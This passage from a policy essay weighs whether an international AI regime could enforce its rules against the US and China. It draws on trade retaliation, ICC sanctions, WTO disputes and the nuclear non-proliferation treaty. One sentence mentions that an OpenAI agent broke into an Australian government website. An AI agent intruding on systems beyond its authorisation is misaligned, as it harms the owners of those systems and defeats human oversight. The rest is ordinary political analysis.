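The governments extended the truce, which was due to end in November 2026, to 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). China continued to suspend its extra tariffs and port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 other companies. Washington continued to suspend the Affiliates Rule and the shipping measures (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*).

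A week later the United States tightened the chip controls anyway. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires an export license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

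China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the pause in its ban on mineral exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, had argued that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. She thought Beijing would do better to work with the friendlier parts of the Trump administration, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce further.

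The chance of retaliation, q, has therefore varied a lot. China did little at first in 2022, retaliated strongly in 2025, and held off in November 2026 even though the new rule targeted its AI companies directly. One reason for restraint is that retaliation weakens a country's leverage. Within days of the October controls, the United States was signing minerals agreements with other countries, and it announced deals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the same trip as the truce. Chinese supply will be much harder to replace for some materials than for others. China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, but only 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited by The Straits Times.

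### Retaliation against the institution

A superpower can also retaliate against the people who make the ruling. The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offenses. In September 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the Court's chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation that included alleged crimes by American personnel in Afghanistan.

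Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, said that because of limited resources he would focus on crimes by the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give less priority to the rest. The sanctions may have influenced his decision, but there is no proof that they did.

After the Court issued an arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the second Trump administration went further, and by the end of 2025 it had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, including Khan. Such sanctions freeze a person's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. They also greatly restrict a person's dealings outside the United States, because foreign banks and international companies are afraid to break them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said American companies had closed his accounts. The Court did not withdraw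 the warrant in 2025.

China also retaliated in March 2021, sanctioning European lawmakers and researchers after the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. In response, the European Parliament refused to consider an investment agreement that China wanted. Unlike a court, a legislature that controls access to a large market can respond to retaliation in this way.

A superpower loses very little by retaliating this way, so an AI agency should expect it. Its inspectors would probably also rely on American cloud services to test models, which would give Washington another way to obstruct them. The agency could keep its own computers and pay its staff through banks with little American business, and its members could promise to compensate anyone a superpower sanctioned. These measures would not help an inspector whose family wanted to live or study in the United States.

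### Trade rulings that the United States lost

The United States has sometimes obeyed international rulings, but its record at the World Trade Organization shows how much its compliance depends on which members bring the complaint. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel for three years. The European Union, Japan and six other members challenged them, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American exports, choosing products such as citrus fruit from Florida and textiles from the Carolinas to cause political trouble before the 2004 election.

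Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, days before the European tariffs could start. He said the steel tariffs had served their purpose. American steel buyers had also campaigned against them, so the threat from Europe was not the only pressure on him. Since the EU never had to impose its tariffs, a count of imposed sanctions would miss this case.

Brazil had less leverage in its dispute over American cotton subsidies. It won the main rulings in 2004 and 2005, but the United States did not change its programs enough to comply. In 2009 arbitrators authorized retaliation worth about $830 million for the following year. Brazil bought too few American goods for tariffs alone to hurt much, so the arbitrators also allowed it to suspend some protection for American patents and copyrights.

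That brought drug makers and media companies into a dispute about cotton. In 2010, just before Brazil was due to retaliate, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It later stopped paying, and the two countries settled in 2014 with a final US payment of $300 million. The United States had changed its cotton program by then, but for several years it had effectively paid Brazil to let it keep breaking the rules.

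In the gambling dispute, Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by about $3.4 billion and was awarded $21 million a year, far less than Brazil. The United States moved to withdraw the commitment it had broken rather than open its gambling market. It offered the EU, Japan and Canada better access to other service markets as compensation, but never settled with Antigua. Antigua's unused right to retaliate has added up to some $400 million since the award in 2007. In theory, Antigua could have used it to sell American films and software without paying the rights holders.

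In 2018 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imported steel, citing national security. The EU responded with tariffs on €2.8 billion of American products, including bourbon and motorcycles, but Trump kept the steel tariff. In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the security argument, and the Biden administration refused to accept the ruling. By then it had agreed to exempt a fixed quantity of EU steel, but it kept the tariff on anything above that.

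### When a superpower gives way

The cases differ in many ways, and there are too few of them for statistical analysis. The table lists the differences that seem to matter most.

| Dispute | What the target would give up | Who at home wanted compliance | Who applied pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steel tariffs, 2002–2003 | A temporary tariff | Steel users and exporters | EU, with seven other complainants | Tariffs lifted |
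| US cotton subsidies | Support for cotton growers | Owners of patents and copyrights, exporters | Brazil | Payments, then partial reform |
| US gambling restrictions | Control over online betting | Few with influence | Antigua | No compliance |
| US steel tariffs from 2018 | A tariff defended as national security | Steel users and exporters | EU, China and others | Tariffs kept, with a quota for the EU |
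| US Affiliates Rule, 2025 | A new export restriction | Manufacturers short of rare earths | China | Rule suspended |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | A war its leaders considered vital | Few who could safely say so | G7, EU and others | War continued |

The two steel disputes are the most useful comparison, because the product was the same, Europe threatened or imposed similar retaliation, and steel users objected both times. The biggest difference was how much each president wanted the tariffs and how far he would defend them as a matter of national security. The contrast between the EU and Antigua suggests that the size of the coalition mattered more when the stakes were low. Russia faced the largest coalition and did not back down.

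The stakes in frontier AI are high for both superpowers because each already treats its leading developers as part of its security. A demand to give up a major training run would therefore meet at least as much resistance as steel tariffs did in 2018. Filing a report or repeating a safety test would be a much smaller concession. The data on modest demands suggest that economic pressure has a reasonable chance of enforcing duties like these, provided the government does not expect the first concession to lead to larger ones.

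Domestic pressure for compliance is likely to be weaker than it was over steel. American factories that bought steel wanted the tariffs gone, whereas companies that use a champion's models would want to keep using them. Rival developers that had kept to the rules might support a penalty, and so would people who fear the technology. The rest of the industry would also press for compliance if the penalty covered all American AI exports, as it would under certification by country. China has fewer independent groups that could press the government in public, although companies that need foreign customers could argue privately for a settlement.

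A strong coalition is easier to imagine against China than against the United States. Washington and its allies control much of the chip supply chain and have already used that control against China. To penalize the United States, the same allies would have to oppose the country that protects them, or even side with China. Europe's market is large enough to make an American company change its products, but the 2018 steel dispute suggests that market access alone would not make Washington abandon something it considered vital. China's 2025 rare-earth controls put more pressure on the US government than any recent European tariff, so a coalition to penalize an American champion would probably need to include China.

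## Whether a regime that exempts superpowers would be legitimate

If no likely coalition can penalize an American champion, an AI regime will leave at least one superpower free to ignore its rules, whether or not the treaty exempts it. All other countries would still have to obey, and their governments could reasonably ask what right the regime has to close a laboratory in Paris or Bangalore when it cannot close one in California or Hangzhou.

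*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. A regime could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Moral argument has to settle the normative question, while the sociological one depends on what governments and citizens think and do.

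### Three tests of the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane set a standard that is less demanding than justice. Countries disagree about what justice requires, and they could hardly make the world fairer without working institutions. The standard has three main criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustices, chiefly violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
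- Comparative benefit: it provides something that countries could not get without it. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- Institutional integrity: there is no pattern of egregious disparity between what it does and its own procedures or main goals.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets. One that lacks integrity may still be legitimate if it protects basic rights and the alternatives are worse.

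Two AI regimes could each control developers in every country except the United States and China. One might exempt those two countries formally, while the other exempts them only in practice, by failing to enforce its rules against them.

Unequal rules do not in themselves violate a human right, so a regime that exempts superpowers could be morally acceptable whether the exemption is formal or de facto. The harder case is a disaster in which an American or Chinese system kills people in another country. Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to act merely because it could and nobody else will. But a regime with a de facto exemption, unlike one with a formal exemption, promised to control that system, and other countries may have skipped precautions because they relied on that promise.

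The de facto exemption may do slightly better than a formal one on comparative benefit. Both regimes could slow the spread of dangerous systems to new countries. But under the de facto exemption the rule still applies to a superpower on paper, and even a rule without a penalty can have some effect, because officials follow routine and critics at home can cite the breach.

The largest difference is in integrity. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s systematically relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI regime that revoked licenses in small countries and overlooked the same breach in California would have the same defect. Buchanan and Keohane also think people should presume an institution illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its own goals. If everyone can foresee that a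 superpower will block any finding against itself, the regime with a de facto exemption has this problem before anyone breaks a rule.

A formal exemption avoids the problem only if the founders are modest about their aims. They could honestly promise to stop frontier AI from spreading to more countries, but not to make it safe everywhere. If they limit their promises in this way, a formal exemption is better than a rule that binds the superpowers only on paper, unless that rule would restrain them substantially even without penalties.

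Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. But signatures alone are weak evidence of consent. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democracy hardly joins the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would harm it too much. A weak democracy would be in the same position with an AI regime that denied chips to nonmembers.

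They want outsiders to have enough information to judge an institution and challenge its goals. If an institution persistently withholds that information, they would presume it illegitimate for that reason alone. An exemption could free a superpower from limits on training but still require it to report incidents and test results. If the superpower were also exempt from disclosure, other countries could not tell whether the arrangement was making them safer.

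### The charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had divided the world arbitrarily into nuclear haves and have-nots. If nuclear deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He called the different standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

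Singh also complained about enforcement. He wrote that China had helped Pakistan with nuclear technology and that Washington had been unwilling or unable to stop it. He thought the entire regime was flawed because nuclear powers that assisted or condoned the spread of weapons faced no penalty. This criticism is more damaging than the complaint about status. The treaty lets China have nuclear weapons but forbids it to help other countries get them, so if Singh was right about Pakistan, China had broken one of the few rules that applied to it.

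India was also defending its own interests. Singh wanted either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, but his article also announced that India was now a nuclear-weapon state. When nuclear exporters made an exception for India ten years later, its government accepted it. A country can sincerely object to an unequal rule and still prefer to join the privileged group rather than abolish the rule. Rising AI powers might likewise object to an exemption for superpowers but accept one for themselves.

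Other critics tried to replace the unequal rule with an equal one. After the treaty's 2015 review conference failed, Common Dreams (2015), an American news site, reported that 107 states had endorsed a pledge to fill the legal gap on prohibiting nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. Its members express concern in the preamble at "the slow pace of nuclear disarmament", but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined.

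The prohibition treaty treats its members equally, unlike the NPT, but it binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons when they joined. An AI treaty with equal rules but no superpowers as members would have a similar weakness. It could still serve as a protest, or as a standard that the superpowers might adopt later.

Complaints about the promise of disarmament have continued. Swain (2025) writes in *The nuclear apartheid* that the five recognized nuclear powers were expected to disarm one day but "that disarmament never came". That goes too far, because the combined American and Russian total has fallen by about 80 percent from roughly 57,000 warheads at the end of the Cold War. In January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks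 of negotiations* (2026). But the arsenals are still enormous, and several countries are now expanding theirs.

### What weaker countries gain

Defenders of the nuclear treaty answer that unequal rules can be justified if the countries with fewer rights also end up better off. The philosopher John Rawls similarly argued that inequality within a society is just only if it helps the worst-off. Without the treaty and the institutions around it, the world might have had 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, according to *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear threats. Nobody can prove that number, but countries without the bomb gained a great deal if their neighbors also stayed without it, since those neighbors were often the most likely to attack them.

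Buchanan and Keohane also argue that weak states have reason to accept an imperfect institution because powerful states generally threaten them more by acting outside it than by dominating it. Without an AI regime, the superpowers would still have the strongest models and control most of the advanced chips, but a regime might at least oblige them to explain their actions.

Whether weaker countries gain from a regime that exempts the superpowers depends on the alternative. Suppose a small country rates its security at 20 with no AI regime, 50 with the exemption and 70 with rules that bind everyone. The exemption leaves it 30 points better off than no regime would, but 20 points worse off than equal rules would. Defenders of the exemption usually compare it with no regime, while critics usually compare it with equal rules. If the superpowers would never accept equal rules, the small country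 should accept the exemption. If they would accept equal rules under pressure, settling early for an exemption could lose the chance to get them.

The first comparison is also less favorable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. If most of the danger comes from American and Chinese laboratories, a regime that exempts them might raise the country's security only from 20 to 25, and the country could easily lose more than that by giving up its own frontier research. Australia's position would be especially awkward because its developers would need a license, while OpenAI, whose agent broke into an Australian government website, would not.

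### Whether unfairness weakens compliance

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and nearly every other state is still a member. If unfairness alone drove countries out, many should have left by now.

The compliance condition used earlier can help explain why they stayed. Let M be the value that a government places on obeying a rule it considers fair. The condition becomes

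p × L + M > G

where p is the chance of a lasting penalty, L is the loss it causes and G is the gain from defiance. In the invented example, the weak member expected to lose 32 from a penalty and would gain only 10 from defiance, so it complied even if M was zero. But if the chance of a penalty fell from 80 to 20 percent, its expected loss would be 8, and it would comply only if M was above 2. When a duty has no penalty at all, M has to exceed G by itself.

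Unfairness should therefore do the most harm where enforcement is weak or duties are voluntary. Relatedly, Buchanan and Keohane argue that moral commitment can preserve support for an institution when coercion isn't credible. An AI regime would probably need this kind of support in its early years, before its members had agreed on how to inspect data centers or act together against a violator.

Stricter nuclear inspections are a partial test of whether countries will accept unequal rules, because no country has to accept the inspections. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. It is in force in 140 states, according to Asterisk, so most countries accepted a heavier burden even though the nuclear powers had not disarmed.

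Brazil has refused to take on new nonproliferation duties, and its 2008 defense strategy ruled them out until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also declined new duties, objecting that Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both complaints are about unequal treatment, but Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology and a program to build a nuclear-powered submarine. Fairness may have been one of Brazil's reasons for refusing, or mainly a respectable way to present the others.

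The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that much of the developing world sees the regime's problems overwhelmingly as matters of justice and fairness. She considers fairness more critical to the future of nuclear rules than to the rules on chemical or biological weapons. The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban the weapons for every member, and India, which refused to sign the nuclear treaty, was an original party to both.

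The chemical weapons treaty also bound the superpowers. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, although Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent on British soil in 2018. Equal rules were easier to accept because chemical weapons had limited military value to countries with nuclear weapons. Frontier AI looks more like nuclear weapons because both superpowers expect it to give them an advantage.

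### The failed review conferences

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet roughly every five years to review it and usually try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, in 2022 and again on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the last draft for adoption because he saw that there was no consensus.

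An important reason the 2026 NPT Review Conference failed to reach agreement was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet, the conference president, then proposed an agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

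*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each of the three failures to a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States, joined by Britain and Canada, blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces occupied. On this reading, we can learn little about unequal rules from the conferences, because none of the countries that blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022 did so out of resentment at the nuclear powers' privileges.

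Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute disagrees, arguing in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) that the focus on Iran hid the draft's own shortcomings. The five recognized nuclear powers, which could agree on little else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from it, leaving a call for "constructive dialogue". InDepthNews (2026) reports that the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will thought the text read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it.

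The two accounts are compatible. This draft failed because of Iran, but the five powers' edits would have disappointed many other governments even if it had passed. Six of those governments, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained afterward that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. The wider membership did win one argument, however, when it stopped the United States from deleting support for the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

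A failed conference is a poor measure of compliance. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document, and Argentina and Brazil still joined the treaty in the 1990s. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) argues that the treaty keeps its legal force but loses political legitimacy when only one side shows restraint. The UN's disarmament chief warned the conference that nuclear powers that neglected their own promises could not assume others would keep theirs. That may prove right, but so far the damage appears mainly in the treaty's diplomacy and in a few countries' refusal to accept further inspections.

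Citizens may not share all their governments' objections to an unequal order. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* reports on a 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. Around the world, people supported having nuclear arsenals for deterrence and also wanted nuclear weapons eliminated. This evidence is indirect, since the finding concerns the weapons rather than the fairness of the treaty.

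### What other governments want from AI rules

Most governments have not had to judge an exemption for superpowers from AI rules, because none has been offered. Their statements about AI since 2025 have mainly been about access and influence. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power and talent were scarce. African governments meeting in Kigali that April proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

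At the July 2025 summit in Brazil of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. The leaders' joint statement backed a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. China signed it, so it was hardly a rejection of Chinese power. The UN General Assembly later created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue open to every member state, but neither can license or punish a developer.

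In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called on middle powers to act together, saying that countries without a seat at the table would be "on the menu". He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centers).

India and the African countries asked for resources, while Carney was more worried about dependence. None of them demanded that a regime be able to punish OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, so access and a real say might satisfy many countries more than equal penalties would. But they all spoke before the American-Chinese dialogue began in September 2026. A concrete proposal for rule by two powers, such as a council of only Washington and Beijing, could provoke much stronger objections.

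### Terms that might make inequality acceptable

Countries asked to accept an exemption could demand something in return. The nuclear order offered versions of four such terms, with mixed results.

| Term | What the nuclear order offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An end date | A treaty lasting 25 years, but no deadline for disarmament | Members made the treaty permanent in 1995 |
| Stricter duties for the exempt | A duty to negotiate disarmament, with lighter inspections | Arsenals shrank after the Cold War, but the last limits on American and Russian forces expired in February 2026 |
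| Shared benefits | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Many members received it, and India gained access to nuclear trade without joining |
| A vote for others | A say at conferences and on amendments | Each nuclear power kept the ability to block both |

The treaty's original term was due to end in 1995, which gave the other members some leverage. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, at a conference that also set a goal of completing a test ban by 1996 and endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The treaty's 2015 review conference ended without agreement because of a dispute over the Middle East plan. Singh objected that the extension made the nuclear powers' privilege permanent.

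An AI treaty could let the exemption expire while the rest of the rules continued. The superpowers would then have to persuade other members to renew it every few years. But if the members refused and still could not enforce the rules, the superpowers would remain exempt in practice. An end date is more useful if it has an automatic consequence, such as returning a superpower's deposit only if it has accepted the common limits.

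An AI regime could impose stricter duties on the countries it exempts, the reverse of the nuclear arrangement, in which the five recognized nuclear powers choose what inspectors may see. The United States and China could keep the right to train frontier models but have to report every serious incident, let foreign experts test models before release and compensate countries harmed by their companies' systems. Economic pressure would be more likely to succeed in enforcing these modest duties than in enforcing a limit on training, and the duties would give other countries some protection from the developers most likely to endanger them.

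The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a precedent for unequal rules that favor weaker members. It gave developing countries about ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them. Every UN member has joined. The lighter duties for developing countries were easier to accept because rich countries had caused most of the damage and substitutes for the chemicals were becoming available. An AI regime could similarly impose heavier requirements on countries whose developers are closer to the frontier.

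Sharing benefits would answer the requests from India and Africa most directly. Exempt countries could provide computing power, access to their best models and help with testing. This would be easier to promise than equal limits, but a superpower could withdraw the help during a dispute. Trump's remark that the leader does not "open it up" to others suggests the current American government would resist sharing its most valuable systems.

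If other countries had a vote, it would probably have to exclude decisions on penalizing a superpower, since neither superpower would let a majority make them. Other members could still elect the agency's head, approve its budget and decide whether an exemption should continue. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, argue that much of the IAEA's success comes from a politically insulated staff that can act as an honest broker. They cite the agency's director general in 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no banned weapons in Iraq. They want Washington to lead on AI rules without monopolizing them, perhaps in partnership with the EU and China.

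ElBaradei's independence made the IAEA more credible, but it did not restrain the United States, which invaded Iraq in March 2003. An independent AI agency could still tell other countries what a superpower's developers were doing, and those countries could decide whether to buy the companies' models or take their own precautions.
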